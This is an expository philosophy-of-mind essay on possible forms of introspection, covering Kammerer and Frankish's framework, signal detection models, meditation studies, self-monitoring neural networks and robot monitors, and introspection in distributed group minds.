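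If chimpanzees apply the simpler theory of mind to themselves, they would represent their own states as relational but not as intentional. Suppose a chimpanzee watches a keeper put a banana under a red bucket. A human in its place could represent herself as believing that the banana is there and as possibly being wrong. The chimpanzee would represent only that it knows where the banana is, as a relation between its mind and the fruit. If it lifted the bucket and found nothing, it could represent that it no longer knows where the banana is, but not that its earlier belief was false. Gopnik's three-year-olds have a similar difficulty when, after finding pencils in a candy box, they say that they expected pencils all along.

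Such a repertoire would still be useful. An ape that represented itself as not knowing where the food was could look before it chose. It could also be mistaken about itself. If the keeper has secretly taken the banana away, the ape represents a link that does not exist, and it cannot describe that kind of mistake. Kammerer and Frankish point out that this is a possible form of introspection even if no chimpanzee has it.

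### Three imagined creatures

Kammerer and Frankish also invent three creatures whose repertoires are further from the human one.

A phenomenalist characterises all of its states as feelings. Each type of state seems to it as basic and distinct as red and green seem to us. A belief about train times would seem to it like another feeling, with no indication that it was about trains. The creature could learn from experience that one feeling usually comes before another, or that a certain feeling comes when dogs are near, but it could not learn this by introspection alone.

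A neuralist characterises its states in the terms of neuroscience, such as dopamine levels and the firing rates of particular pathways.

A controller represents its states only as abilities to affect the world. For example, it finds that it can pay for things and withdraw cash, where a person would find that she believes her card's PIN is 3336.

If an aggressive stranger stepped in front of each creature and started shouting, the creature's representation of itself, translated into English, might read roughly as follows, with a human and the relational repertoire included for comparison.

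| Mind | What it represents about itself |
|---|---|
| Human | I see him, I think he may hit me, and I am afraid |
| Relational mind | I see him, and I know where the exit is |
| Phenomenalist | I am in state X, and now also in state Y |
| Neuralist | My amygdala is more active and my noradrenaline is rising |
| Controller | I can't walk straight or talk back any more, but I can still run |

All five may be equally frightened, and all may run, but they differ in what else they can do with the information. The human can ask whether the man is likely to hit her. The phenomenalist can leave early next time if it has learned that state Y tends to end in flight. The controller knows at once what it can still do but may not know why it has lost its other abilities. This matters because fear and drink can both stop a creature walking straight, but they call for different remedies. Kammerer and Frankish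 leave open whether any of the three repertoires would work well enough to be worth having.

### Could people become neuralists?

The neuralist comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thinks that people could learn to introspect as it does. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), he argues that we learn most of our introspective distinctions, often slowly, from the psychological vocabulary of the people around us. With a better vocabulary, we could notice more even if our inner mechanisms stayed the same. He compares this to musical training. A child hears a symphony as a single voice, but forty years later, as its conductor, the same person can hear and identify separate chords. Churchland thinks that people who had mastered a completed neuroscience, and had practised applying it to themselves, could likewise pick out dopamine levels and firing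 rates. He expects this to feel exactly like ordinary introspection, because he thinks that mental states are brain states and that people therefore already introspect brain states.

Churchland suggests a test using Mary, a neuroscientist imagined by Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything about the brain's visual system but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Suppose someone shows her a red object without telling her its colour. If Mary has learned to introspect in neuroscientific terms, Churchland thinks she might be able to report that a certain network in her brain is firing at 90 hertz, and that a tomato would have the same effect. He points out that skilled musicians can imagine an unusual chord from its name and then recognise it when they first hear it.

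Mandik (2006), in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such*, explains how introspecting a brain state would differ from inferring it. Someone who sees steam rising from a cup can infer that the coffee is hot. On Churchland's account, if she learns to apply the concept of heat automatically, without inference, she sees that it is hot. Likewise, a person introspects activity in V5, a brain area involved in seeing motion, if she automatically applies the concept of V5 activity whenever she has a sensation of motion.

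In *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* (1985), Sydney Shoemaker accepts that people might learn to make such reports, but he questions whether the awareness behind them would be introspective. A trained woman who feels frightened might say "my amygdala is active" only because she has learned that the two go together. She would have introspected her fear and inferred the amygdala activity. Making the report quickly would not show that she had introspected that activity, since Gopnik's chess expert also reasons too fast to notice that he is reasoning.

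A more informative question is whether the training lets her group her states more finely. If she can now tell apart, without instruments, two brain states that used to feel the same, she has gained more than new labels. Otherwise, she has changed only how she characterises states she could already distinguish. Churchland's musicians hear differences they used to miss, so he clearly hopes for finer grouping as well. But practice can only bring out differences that already affect the introspective device. If two firing rates affect it identically, learning neuroscience won't help her tell them apart.

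Some philosophers think that even the new labels are impossible. They hold a stronger version of transparency than Byrne's, on which a person who examines her experience of a blue square finds only the blueness and squareness of the object in front of her, and nothing about the experience. Mandik replies with the example of a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury carries information about both the temperature and the height itself, so someone could relabel the scale in millimetres and use the thermometer to measure the height of its mercury. He sees no reason why a person could not similarly relearn what to conclude from her sensations. He suspects that the stronger thesis seems right because children learn to call objects blue long before they hear of sensations of blue, and they keep the habit of attending to objects.

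Mandik's reply is enough to show that a neuralist mind is possible. Whether humans could become neuralists depends on how much information about the brain reaches their introspective mechanisms, and we cannot determine that from the thermometer example.

### Reading human categories into a report

A phenomenalist who grew up among English speakers would learn to say "I am afraid" when it was in state Y, because people around it say that in similar situations. A listener would conclude that it represented itself as being in a state about a danger, when it represented only a feeling. Listeners could make this mistake about any system that uses human words, because they would assume that it also uses human categories. The system could even group its states differently. A robot that sorted its states by how much energy they used might have learned to say "anxious" of every high-energy state,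 including the one it was in when doing long division.

The mistake is especially easy to make with language models, because they learn to talk about minds from text that humans wrote. The LessWrong post *Introspection in LLMs* asks what such a model would say about itself if it could not introspect. Sentences like "I am unable to form self-ascriptive attitudes" are probably rare in its training data, while ordinary human talk about thoughts and feelings is very common, so the model might well talk that way without introspecting. The post recommends tasks in which a model has to express an internal state through some arbitrary action, as animals do in experiments.

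Kammerer and Frankish expect artificial systems that deal with people, such as care robots, to need mental concepts close to ours. Systems that communicate mainly with one another would not need such concepts and could develop very different ones. If such a system had to report its mental states to a human supervisor, it would have to translate them into human concepts, and the supervisor might never learn what the translation left out.

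The problem also arises between people. Some linguists say that words for "want", "think", "know" and "feel" exist across languages, while "experience" does not translate so easily. But speakers of two languages could introspect in the same way and describe the results differently, or their mental states could differ before they introspect. Kammerer and Frankish suggest giving people a task, such as a perceptual test, and asking what they experience as they do it. If two groups perform equally well but describe their experiences differently, their perceptions are probably much the same, and the difference may lie in how they introspect. Researchers would still have to check that both groups used the same words in the same sense.

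## Describing how an introspective process works: directness, format and flexibility

Two robots could sort their mental states in exactly the same way but get the information by different means. One might have a sensor wired to its anger, while the other might run a program that analysed recordings of its voice to work out when it had been angry. Kammerer and Frankish describe such differences along three dimensions: what goes into an introspective device, what comes out of it, and how far the rest of the mind can change the way it works.

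An introspective process is more direct when fewer steps separate a mental state from the introspective representation of it. A mercury thermometer is very direct, because warm air makes the mercury expand and the height of the mercury is the reading. A digital thermometer is less direct, because a chip has to convert the sensor's signal into a number. A weather app is very indirect, because a distant sensor takes a measurement, a computer processes it, a server sends out the result, and a phone displays it. In the most direct case possible, the mental state is itself part of the representation, as acquaintance theorists believe.

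The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often hold introspective knowledge to be more immediate than sensory knowledge. Kammerer and Frankish, however, use "directness" to describe the chain of causes behind introspective knowledge, and a person may have no idea how long that chain is. If Carruthers is right, people's knowledge of their own beliefs feels immediate even though it comes through inner speech and interpretation.

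Format is whether the representation is more like a sensation or more like a belief. A warm feeling would be at the sensation-like end if it rose and fell with the cyclist's anger, had no separable parts and led to no conclusions. The belief "I am angry with the driver" is at the other end. The cyclist can rearrange its parts to form new thoughts, such as "the driver is angry with me". She can also combine it with the belief that she rides badly when angry, and conclude that she should stop for a minute. A warm feeling that nearly always prompted the thought "I am angry" would fall somewhere in the middle.

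Kammerer and Frankish acknowledge that this dimension combines three features: whether the representation uses concepts, whether its parts can recombine, and how well it connects with the mind's other beliefs. They treat the three as one to keep the scheme simple, but the features can vary independently. Suppose a robot's device produces coded messages, such as "anger, high" and "fear, low", that only switch on a warning light. The messages have recombinable parts but no connection to the robot's reasoning. The cyclist's warm feeling has no such parts but quickly affects what she thinks. Both would land near the middle of the scale for opposite reasons, though the feeling would be much more useful for self-control. Anyone describing an unfamiliar mind would do better to report the three features separately.

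Flexibility is how far the rest of the mind can change the way the device works. Vision is inflexible, because many illusions persist after people learn the truth. For example, two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The mechanisms that represent social norms in people are much more flexible. A traveller can learn when to bow and when to take off her shoes, then return to her old habits when she gets home. Introspection could fall in between these cases. A mind might control when it introspected and whether it examined its beliefs or its perceptions, but not the method or the form of the results.

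A device's position on these scales limits its repertoire. A device with sensation-like output can do little to characterise the states it picks out, and only an inflexible device has a fixed repertoire. Kammerer and Frankish say that devices could also vary in accuracy, speed, use of resources and how the rest of the mind uses their output.

### Where the theories of human introspection fall

Kammerer and Frankish draw a diagram with the three dimensions as its axes, so every possible device has a place in it. They mark the main theories of human introspection on the diagram. They accept that the exact locations are debatable, so the positions below are approximate.

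| Theory | Directness | Format | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense | High | Sensation-like | Low |
| Inner sense with concepts | High | Belief-like | Low |
| Inner sense with a learned theory | High | Belief-like | High |
| Transparency | Debatable | Belief-like | Debatable |
| Theory of mind that the person applies herself | Low | Belief-like | High |
| Theory of mind in a fixed module | High or low | Belief-like | Low |
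| Acquaintance | As high as possible | Unclear | Unclear |

The learned theory in the third row is Churchland's proposal that people could learn to introspect in the terms of neuroscience. He and Armstrong agree that introspection is direct but disagree about how much education can change it. Gopnik and Carruthers both think that people apply a theory of mind to themselves, but Gopnik thinks children revise this theory as they grow up, while Carruthers thinks it belongs to a relatively fixed mental faculty. Such a faculty would be direct if it had inside information about the mind's states, and indirect if it had to infer them from behaviour.

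Transparency is harder to classify as direct or indirect. A person who follows Byrne's rule attends to the world rather than to her own mind, which seems indirect. But she can apply the rule only to something she already believes, so there are few steps between that belief and her belief that she has it.

### Regions that no theory of humans occupies

Kammerer and Frankish mark three places in the diagram where they find no theory of human introspection. Two of these are versions of what they call self-applied social perception. Some philosophers think that people literally see that a friend is angry or hear that she is sad, rather than inferring it from her face or voice. A creature could perceive its own mental states in the same way.

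They imagine a creature that cannot detect its emotions directly. A system it is unaware of monitors its behaviour and how others respond. When the creature raises its voice, waves its hands and frightens the people around it, the system makes it see the colour red. Signs of sadness make it see blue, and signs of bitterness make it see yellow. The output is a sensation, as in Armstrong's inner sense, but the process that produces it is very indirect. In the inflexible version, the colours never change. In the flexible version, which occupies the second empty place, training and attention can add new shades that distinguish emotions more finely.

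This creature would make mistakes that a creature with a direct sensor would not. It would see nothing unusual when it fumed alone in silence, but it might see red throughout a performance as an angry king on stage. As it got better at hiding its anger from others, it would also become less aware of that anger. But its device would be better than a direct sensor at warning the creature when it was frightening people, whatever it felt.

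The third empty place is for a flexible inner sense, which would monitor mental states directly and produce sensations, but learning and attention could change how it did so. A creature with this sense could learn to pick out quite different patterns in its mental life without acquiring concepts for them. Kammerer and Frankish think some forms of meditation may come close, though they doubt whether meditation is flexible enough.

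The diagram would have more gaps if it covered one type of mental state at a time. Gopnik's theory, for example, is mainly about beliefs and desires, and leaves open how people know about their itches.

All three dimensions describe the introspective device rather than how a particular act of introspection unfolds. One commentator on Kammerer and Frankish's article, who discusses only human minds, suggests that introspection can be selective, cumulative, predictive or some combination of these. A man with toothache might select the throbbing and ignore everything else about the pain. He might build up a picture of his mood over an afternoon, one observation at a time. Or he might expect a meeting to annoy him and represent his annoyance partly based on that expectation. Two devices at the same position in the diagram could introspect in different ways.

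### Can people change how they introspect?

If human introspection is flexible, training should be able to change it, and meditation is the most obvious training to examine. Kammerer and Frankish report a claim that all meditative techniques lead to the same condition, a "pure consciousness" with no specific content. If so, meditation gives people a new way to represent a mental state in introspection, as having no particular character. Other researchers say that different traditions lead their followers to classify mental states differently, perhaps because the followers start from different theories. That would suggest that people's beliefs can influence their introspection.

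In *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012) studied 38 people with between one and 15,000 hours of meditation experience. After spending half an hour attending to each part of the body in turn, participants rated how clear or intense their sensations had been in 20 regions. Fox and colleagues compared the ratings with published data on each region's sensitivity, measured by how far apart two touches must be for people to feel them as separate. The average correlation between ratings and sensitivity was 0.46 among the nine most experienced meditators and about zero among the nine least experienced, where 1 would be a perfect match.

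The experts may have been repeating what they were taught. The measurements came from other people, so the experts' ratings matched the sensitivity of a typical body and not necessarily their own. Teachers in this tradition say that sensations tend to be clear in the fingertips and face and dull in the back and legs, which roughly matches the measurements. Someone who had heard this many times could give accurate ratings without introspecting any better than a novice. The experts were also about twenty years older than the novices on average, and nobody had tested them before they took up meditation. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. A study listed in *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* compared 15 experienced meditators with 15 people who had never meditated and found no significant difference in awareness of the heart.

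A change in what people report may not be a change in introspection. A man who comes home from a month's meditation retreat might say that he is hardly ever angry now. He may be angry less often, he may be just as angry but represent the anger differently, or he may notice the same anger as before but have picked up his teacher's way of talking about it. Kammerer and Frankish distinguish these as changes before, during and after introspection. To reduce the influence of changes before and after it, they suggest studying the same person over time and looking for effects of meditation on reports made when the person isn't meditating.

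Cultures seem to differ in how they classify emotions and in whether they separate thoughts from feelings, though a belief-desire core of theory of mind may be universal. These differences could reflect local ideas about minds rather than different ways of introspecting. Kammerer, Cova and Gaillard have compared how people who perform equally well on a perceptual task judge the richness of their visual experience, but this work has not yet been extended across cultures and languages.

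The line between introspection and description is also not always clear. If people learn what they think by interpreting their inner speech, as Carruthers proposes, a new vocabulary changes the material they interpret. If they instead have an inner scanner, as Armstrong proposes, a new vocabulary may change only how they describe the scanner's output. So the claim that learning a language changed someone's introspection depends on a theory of how introspection works.

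### Signal detection theory

A person can report more sensations either because she has become better at detecting them or because she has become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to evaluate radar and psychologists later applied to perception, provides a separate measure of each.

Suppose an experimenter gives a woman a faint tap on the finger in 100 trials and no tap in another 100. She reports feeling a tap in 84 of the trials that had one, a hit rate of 0.84, and in 16 of the trials without one, a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces an internal response whose strength varies randomly along a bell curve, which is centred higher for trials with a tap than for trials without. The woman says yes whenever the response is stronger than some threshold, which psychologists call her criterion.

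To find out how far apart the curves are, one converts each rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve that corresponds to it. A rate of 0.84 gives about 1, and a rate of 0.16 gives about −1. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the difference:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1 − (−1) = 2

The centres of the two curves are therefore about two standard deviations apart. Her criterion, c, is:

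c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × [1 + (−1)] = 0

A value of zero means that her criterion lies halfway between the curves and that she is not biased towards either answer.

Now suppose she becomes anxious not to miss a tap. Her hit rate rises to 0.93, but her false-alarm rate rises to 0.31. The z-scores are now about 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still 2 while c has fallen to −0.5. She reports more taps but is no better at telling taps from nothing, and she gives slightly fewer correct answers overall.

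Mylius, Guendelman and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, found a difference of this kind between 31 experienced meditators and 33 people who spend several hours a week reading, which also involves sitting still and concentrating. Each participant tried to detect very weak electrical pulses to a finger. The researchers expected the meditators to be more accurate, but found instead that they had a lower criterion, meaning they were more willing to report a pulse. The task may have hidden some difference in sensitivity, because the experimenters first adjusted the pulses until each person felt about half of them. An earlier study had found that a week of body-scan meditation did increase sensitivity and reduce false alarms. Detecting a pulse is perception of the body rather than introspection, but the result shows how easily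 one could mistake a greater willingness to report sensations for a sharper awareness of them.

Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, applies signal detection theory to introspection. He assumes that introspection is an ordinary capacity that works better in some conditions than in others, as vision works better in good light. The equivalent of lighting is the intensity of the experience, which he calls its mental strength. When a person attends to an experience, it produces an internal introspective response. A more intense experience usually produces a stronger response, but random noise can make the response too strong or too weak. The person then compares the response with a criterion to judge, for instance, whether she is in pain. Her confidence depends on how far the response lies from the criterion.

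Morales illustrates the model with a visit to the dentist. A patient with a severe toothache will almost certainly judge that she is in pain. An hour after she takes painkillers, the ache is faint, and she may sincerely but wrongly say that it has gone. Morales gives no figures, but if d′ is 3 for the severe pain and 1 for the faint pain, and the patient's criterion is unbiased in each case, she will miss the severe pain about 7 per cent of the time and the faint pain about 31 per cent of the time.

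Another patient has the same faint pain but knows from experience that toothache takes hours to fade, so he needs less evidence to conclude that he still has it. If his criterion is half a standard deviation lower, he will miss the pain only 16 per cent of the time, but he will also report pain half of the times when he has none.

Morales describes a frightened dental patient under a powerful anaesthetic who yelps and reports intense pain before the dentist has touched her. Fear and the vibration of the instruments may have produced an unusually strong introspective response, or fear may have lowered her criterion for judging that she is in pain. Morales thinks her report needs some such explanation because she cannot really be in pain. But he also mentions that people feel intense pain in limbs they no longer have. If people can feel pain in a missing limb, they may also be able to feel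 it in a numb tooth, so the patient may have been right.

The case points to a general difficulty with the model. An experimenter can count hits and false alarms for taps because she decides when to deliver them, but nobody has a similar record of when a patient was in pain, apart from what the patient says and does. Morales says he is borrowing the theory's insights rather than its exact mathematics. That is reasonable, but it makes the model better for explaining possible errors than for identifying actual ones.

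Morales regards his model as a version of inner sense. Christopher Hill objects to such theories on the grounds that attending to a sensation can alter it, while looking at an object leaves the object unchanged. Morales accepts that attending to a pain may make it worse, but replies that the proper comparison is with perceptual processing, and that attending to an object changes how it looks.

### A network that bets on its own answers

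In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built artificial neural networks to model how people judge their own performance. They wanted to reproduce experiments in which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey asked people to answer a question and then bet on whether they were right. One participant was GY, a man with blindsight, who can locate some objects in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. When the objects were faint, GY gave the right location 74 per cent of the time but bet high on only about one in six of his correct answers.

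Each of the models for this task consists of two connected networks, and it produces an answer and a bet as follows:

1. A pattern of numbers representing the stimulus enters the input layer of the first network.
2. The first network passes the pattern through a middle layer and produces a copy of it at the output layer. The most active output unit gives the answer.
3. In the second network, a set of comparator units subtracts each output from the matching input. Together, the differences show where the copy went wrong.
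4. Two betting units, one for high and one for low, each add up the differences after multiplying them by adjustable weights. The more active unit determines the bet.

The first network learns to copy patterns by repeatedly correcting its errors. The comparators have fixed connections, so they need no training. Pasquali and colleagues trained the remaining weights, which lead to the betting units, to produce a high bet when the answer was right and a low one when it was wrong.

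This training could have taught the second network only that certain stimuli are easy. To rule that out, Pasquali and colleagues trained another set of networks to bet on random patterns. They then erased what the first network had learned, froze the betting weights, and trained the model to recognise which strings of letters, such as "TSXVPP", followed the rules of an artificial grammar. After long training, the networks answered correctly 98 per cent of the time. They bet well, meaning high on right answers or low on wrong ones, 65 per cent of the time. The betting skill had carried over to the new task to some extent, but the bets were far too cautious, since a network that always bet high would have bet well 98 per cent of the time.

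In the blindsight simulation, Pasquali and colleagues imitated GY's faint stimuli by adding noise to the input. The networks still gave the right answer 78.5 per cent of the time, but only 48.5 per cent of their bets were good, compared with 66 per cent for clear stimuli. Pasquali and colleagues take this as a close match to a person who performs well without being aware of what he knows.

The networks' betting matches GY's less closely than it appears to. With noisy input, the networks bet high on 37 per cent of their right answers and only 9 per cent of their wrong ones, whereas GY, when shown faint objects, bet high slightly more often when he was wrong. If a high bet on a right answer counts as a hit and a high bet on a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ for the networks' bets is about 1.0 with noisy input and 1.1 with clear input. The noise mostly made the networks bet high less often, and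 barely reduced how well their bets separated right answers from wrong ones.

Pasquali and colleagues emphasise that confidence in their networks depends on how well the copy agrees with the original, whereas in standard signal detection models it depends on the strength of the same signal that determined the answer. A station announcement can be loud but garbled, and a passenger who relied on loudness alone would be too sure of which platform she had heard.

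Pasquali and colleagues also built a simpler version for a gambling game in which players choose between decks of cards. The second network receives the activity of the first network's middle layer and learns from wins and losses how to bet. They do not think this version represents its own accuracy, because its bets are tied to a particular task and the feedback from it. It might have learned only which decks usually win.

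### Placing the two models in the diagram

Neither model came out of the philosophical debate for which Kammerer and Frankish designed their scheme, so the two are a good test of it. In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga tries to place each model on the scheme's three dimensions, leaving out the gambling version of the network.

| Dimension | Morales's signal detection model | The two-part network of Pasquali and colleagues |
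|---|---|---|
| Directness | High or low, depending on which stage counts | Low, because the bet depends on a comparison |
| Format | Apparently belief-like | Belief-like, because a bet expresses a degree of belief |
| Flexibility | Fairly high | Low, because the main connections are fixed |

Pasquali and colleagues specified every connection in the network, so we can describe its directness, format and flexibility fairly definitely. The betting weights stayed fixed in the grammar simulation, so Dołęga's claim that the network has to be retrained for each new task is not quite right. But the second network cannot redirect itself to a different part of the mind or change what it compares.

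Morales's model is hard to classify as direct or indirect because it divides introspection into two stages. A pain, for example, first produces an introspective response, which looks like a direct process. The person then judges what the response means, and many researchers regard setting a criterion for such judgments as a kind of inference. Whether the model counts as direct depends on which stage is more important.

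Its format is also uncertain. The output seems to be a judgment that a response belongs to a class of experience, such as throbbing or stabbing pain. But Dołęga cannot tell whether the model characterises experiences or only groups them.

The model may be less flexible than it seems. Dołęga rates it as flexible because it applies to any conscious experience and because people seem to have some control over their criterion. He adds that much of this flexibility comes from the generality of signal detection theory. One can calculate d′ for a smoke alarm as well as for a radiologist or a sniffer dog, but that does not make the alarm flexible. Whether a mind can redirect its introspection depends on the underlying mechanism, which the model leaves mostly unspecified.

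Dołęga concludes that the scheme works, although models will tend to occupy fuzzy regions of the diagram rather than points. He suggests making the scheme more precise by adding dimensions, such as reliability, how much introspection distorts its targets, and how aware people are that they are introspecting. Placing the models on the diagram also gave him ideas for improving them. For instance, someone could build a network that expressed a range of confidence rather than choosing between two bets, and then ask whether its output was still belief-like.

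In *A Framework for Self-Representational Capacities?*, Spener questions whether a map as ambitious as Kammerer and Frankish's is feasible. She distinguishes between real systems, models of those systems, and the general frameworks that researchers use to build models.

Dołęga's results give her doubt some support. A person's introspective device has a position in the diagram even if nobody knows what it is. The network has one because it describes a particular device in enough detail. Signal detection theory is a framework that fits a direct scanner and a device that interprets behaviour equally well, so it has no definite position. Adding dimensions to the diagram would not give it one, because the theory would leave most of them open too.

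Besides points, Kammerer and Frankish suggest using lines, surfaces and volumes to represent families of devices. But a model could fill a large region either because it is meant to cover many different devices or because its author has one device in mind and hasn't said which. A clearer statement of how a pain produces an introspective response would settle which is true of Morales's model. Until then, his model is more useful for describing how well a device performs than what kind of device it is.

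## Counting the introspective processes and finding the edge of the mind

Directness, format and flexibility describe a single introspective device, but a mind could have several. Kammerer and Frankish imagine building up a mind's introspection in stages. The most unified mind has one device that works in one way and produces a few similar representations. An engineer could make that device produce a wider variety of representations, then add a second device that uses a different process, and then more. At the other end of the scale, the mind has many different devices and nothing coordinates them.

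Coordination depends on what happens to the devices' outputs. Suppose a robot has a sensor that responds directly to its anger by producing a warm feeling, and a program that analyzes its voice and produces beliefs such as "I am angry" or "I am sad". When the robot is furious but speaks calmly, the sensor registers anger and the program does not. The robot's engineer could add a workspace that combines the two outputs before they reach the rest of the mind. The robot could then think "I am angry but I don't sound it", which neither device could have produced alone. Or she could have the sensor cover only anger and the program only sadness, which would prevent conflicts but also stop the devices from correcting each other. If she does neither, the outputs compete, and whichever has more influence at the time determines whether the robot counts to ten or carries on arguing.

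Kammerer and Frankish describe a whole introspective system with a formula:

PI = u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂, …}

PI is a possible form of introspection, each D is a device, each R is the repertoire of the device beside it, and u measures the unity between devices. The robot's formula has two pairs, u{D₁R₁, D₂R₂}, with these values:

- D₁ is the anger sensor, which is direct, sensation-like and inflexible.
- R₁ contains one distinction, between warmth and no warmth.
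- D₂ is the voice program, which is indirect and belief-like. It is flexible if the robot can retrain it.
- R₂ contains the concepts "angry", "sad" and "calm".
- u is high if the robot has a workspace and low if the outputs compete.

Kammerer and Frankish do not say how to calculate u. Unity combines the number of devices, how alike they are and how well they work together, so a single value would hide important differences. Fifty different devices that share a workspace might score the same as two similar devices that don't interact. An investigator would do better to report the three factors separately.

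### Is human introspection one process or many?

Most theorists have assumed that people introspect with one type of mechanism, or with a few that work together. Christopher Hill and Jesse Prinz think there are many, with different mechanisms for different kinds of mental state. Schwitzgebel (2011) goes further in *Introspection, What?*, arguing that even a single introspective judgment usually comes from many processes, and that the mixture changes from one judgment to the next. He compares introspecting to taking in a poster at a science fair. A visitor looks at the poster, listens to the student who made it, rules out interpretations that would make it silly, and asks a few questions, all without a special faculty for posters.

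In one of his examples, Schwitzgebel asks himself what emotion he is feeling as he writes the paper. He notices that his lips are pursed and his chest is tight, and a picture of a blank screen comes to mind. He thinks about how little time he has left, feels worse, and decides that he is tense about the deadline. He reached this judgment using awareness of his body, knowledge of his situation, mental imagery and a small experiment, in which he thought about the deadline to see what changed. The feeling may also have influenced the judgment directly. The judgment may even have influenced the feeling, since he may have begun with a vague tension from too much coffee, which turned into anxiety about the deadline when he considered that explanation.

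A defender of a single mechanism could accept all this and still say that only one of these processes is introspection. On this view, thinking about the deadline changes Schwitzgebel's feeling before introspection begins, one mechanism then detects the tension, and background knowledge affects how he describes the result afterwards. The defender could also use Morales's signal detection model to include expectations, since knowing about the deadline would lower Schwitzgebel's criterion for judging that he is anxious.

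Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can isolate the middle step. Parts of the brain track one another constantly, mostly without the person knowing, so tracking alone is not enough for introspection. He thinks tracking becomes introspection only when it mixes with the other processes that produce conscious judgments. He also considers a case in which a sinus infection makes his cheeks ache. When he stops thinking about the deadline, the ache remains, so he concludes that he must be anxious about something else too. This is an introspective mistake, but he made it in interpreting his experiment, which the defender would not count as part of introspection.

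Brain damage could provide better evidence about the number of introspective processes. Psychologists divide memory into separate systems partly because some patients lose one kind and keep another, while other patients show the reverse. Schwitzgebel admits that nobody has found such a clear pattern for introspection. He thinks most of the processes involved exist mainly for other purposes, so damage to one of them might look like a problem with memory or body awareness. The lack of a clear pattern would be a problem for him if he thought people had many specialised introspective devices. A patient who perceived and reasoned normally but could no longer introspect would be much stronger evidence for a single mechanism.

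If Schwitzgebel is right, Kammerer and Frankish's formula fits people awkwardly. It lists a mind's devices as though they were permanent, but on his account people recruit eyesight, memory and inference as they need them. The list would change from one judgment to the next, and most of the items on it would also have uses other than introspection.

### Monitors that watch one another

An engineer might have reason to build several introspective devices even if one would normally be enough. Kennedy (2008), in *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation*, considers a robot whose enemies can tamper with its software. If the robot has only one central monitor, an enemy can attack it, and the monitor has no independent way to check itself. A second monitor above it would need a third, and so on without end. Kennedy instead proposes several monitors that watch both the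 robot's reasoning and one another. As Sloman (2008) points out in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, an intruder must then disable all of them at once to avoid detection.

Kennedy tested a simplified version in a virtual world where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The training and testing had three stages:

1. In a safe environment, two monitors learned which software rules normally operated during each of the vehicle's activities.
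2. Kennedy introduced faults into the vehicle's ordinary reasoning. The monitors took turns repairing them, and each learned how the other behaved when it was working properly.
3. Faults could now occur anywhere, including in the monitors. When a monitor found an unusual pattern of rules and the vehicle's situation had unexpectedly got worse, it replaced the faulty part with a trusted backup.

The repairs worked, and Kennedy later trained a group of three monitors in a similar way. She cautions that doing this for a large real-world system remains a significant challenge.

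Monitors need to differ to check each other, because one that used exactly the same knowledge and methods as another would have no grounds for questioning it. One monitor might track which rules the robot used while another tracked the contents of its short-term memory, so they could disagree about what had gone wrong. Kennedy imagines such a robot explaining itself in words like "I suspect that I made a mistake at step S, but I must allow that it was step U." The "I" that suspects is one monitor, the "I" that made the mistake is the reasoning system, and the "I" that allows for another explanation is the other monitor.

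Kennedy suggests that the first monitor to reach a decision should block the others until its repair has made some progress, so that the monitors don't undo each other's repairs. This is risky if an enemy controls that monitor, so she also considers a majority vote. Either way, extra monitors take up computing time, and a mistaken repair can disrupt reasoning that was working well.

Kammerer and Frankish conclude that many separate introspective devices might suit artificial systems, though perhaps not animals, which are not open to attack in the same way. Kennedy's work supports the use of many devices, but her monitors vote and take turns, so they are well coordinated and her design is not an example of extreme disunity. Sloman does not claim that anything like her design occurs in nature.

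### A computer and 200 robots

Kennedy's monitors all belong to one robot, but if the parts of a system have their own bodies and do some of their own thinking, it may be unclear whether they belong to the same mind. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) develop an example from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* in their paper *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and exchanges signals with ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots on the surface. Schwitzgebel and Nelson call this system an ancillary mind, assuming that computers can have minds and that minds depend on how a system processes information.

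If the robots only send camera and microphone feeds to Aleph, which does all the thinking, there is one mind with many eyes and ears. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only relays messages, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think, but their signals carry little information and the receiver has to interpret each one, there are 201 minds. If they all think and their signals are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where the thinking takes place, there is one mind spread over 201 locations. Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in systems between these last two cases.

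For example, Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen of its robots represent the flowers as 50 per cent blue, and four represent them as 70 per cent blue. Aleph could adopt the majority's figure of 50 per cent. It could also take an average, weighted by the number of robots:

(16/20 × 50) + (4/20 × 70) = 40 + 14 = 54 per cent

Aleph could instead keep both figures, with 80 per cent confidence in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The average is a figure no robot arrived at, and it hides the disagreement. Aleph then sends its result to the robots, and the four in the minority might accept it or settle on something in between.

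Decisions can also be shared. Robot A1 might form a plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, and receive a plan from Aleph to pick another, with a strength of 2.6. A1 carries out its own plan because it is stronger, and would carry out Aleph's if the strengths were reversed.

Suppose Aleph sends robot A3 a correction that should change its estimate to 60 per cent. The correction may not have worked, so Aleph queries A3, which replies with 60. If A3 is part of the same mind as Aleph, that mind has represented one of its own current states, which is introspection. If A3 has a separate mind, Aleph has found out what someone else thinks, which is communication. The query can't show which of these happened, because the same signals could pass over the same link in either case. If there is no definite answer to whether Aleph and A3 share a mind, there is also no definite answer to whether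 Aleph introspected.

Placing the query in Kammerer and Frankish's diagram wouldn't help either, since both introspection and communication can be direct or indirect, belief-like or sensation-like, and flexible or inflexible. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest another dimension, running from processes that represent one's own mind to processes that represent someone else's.

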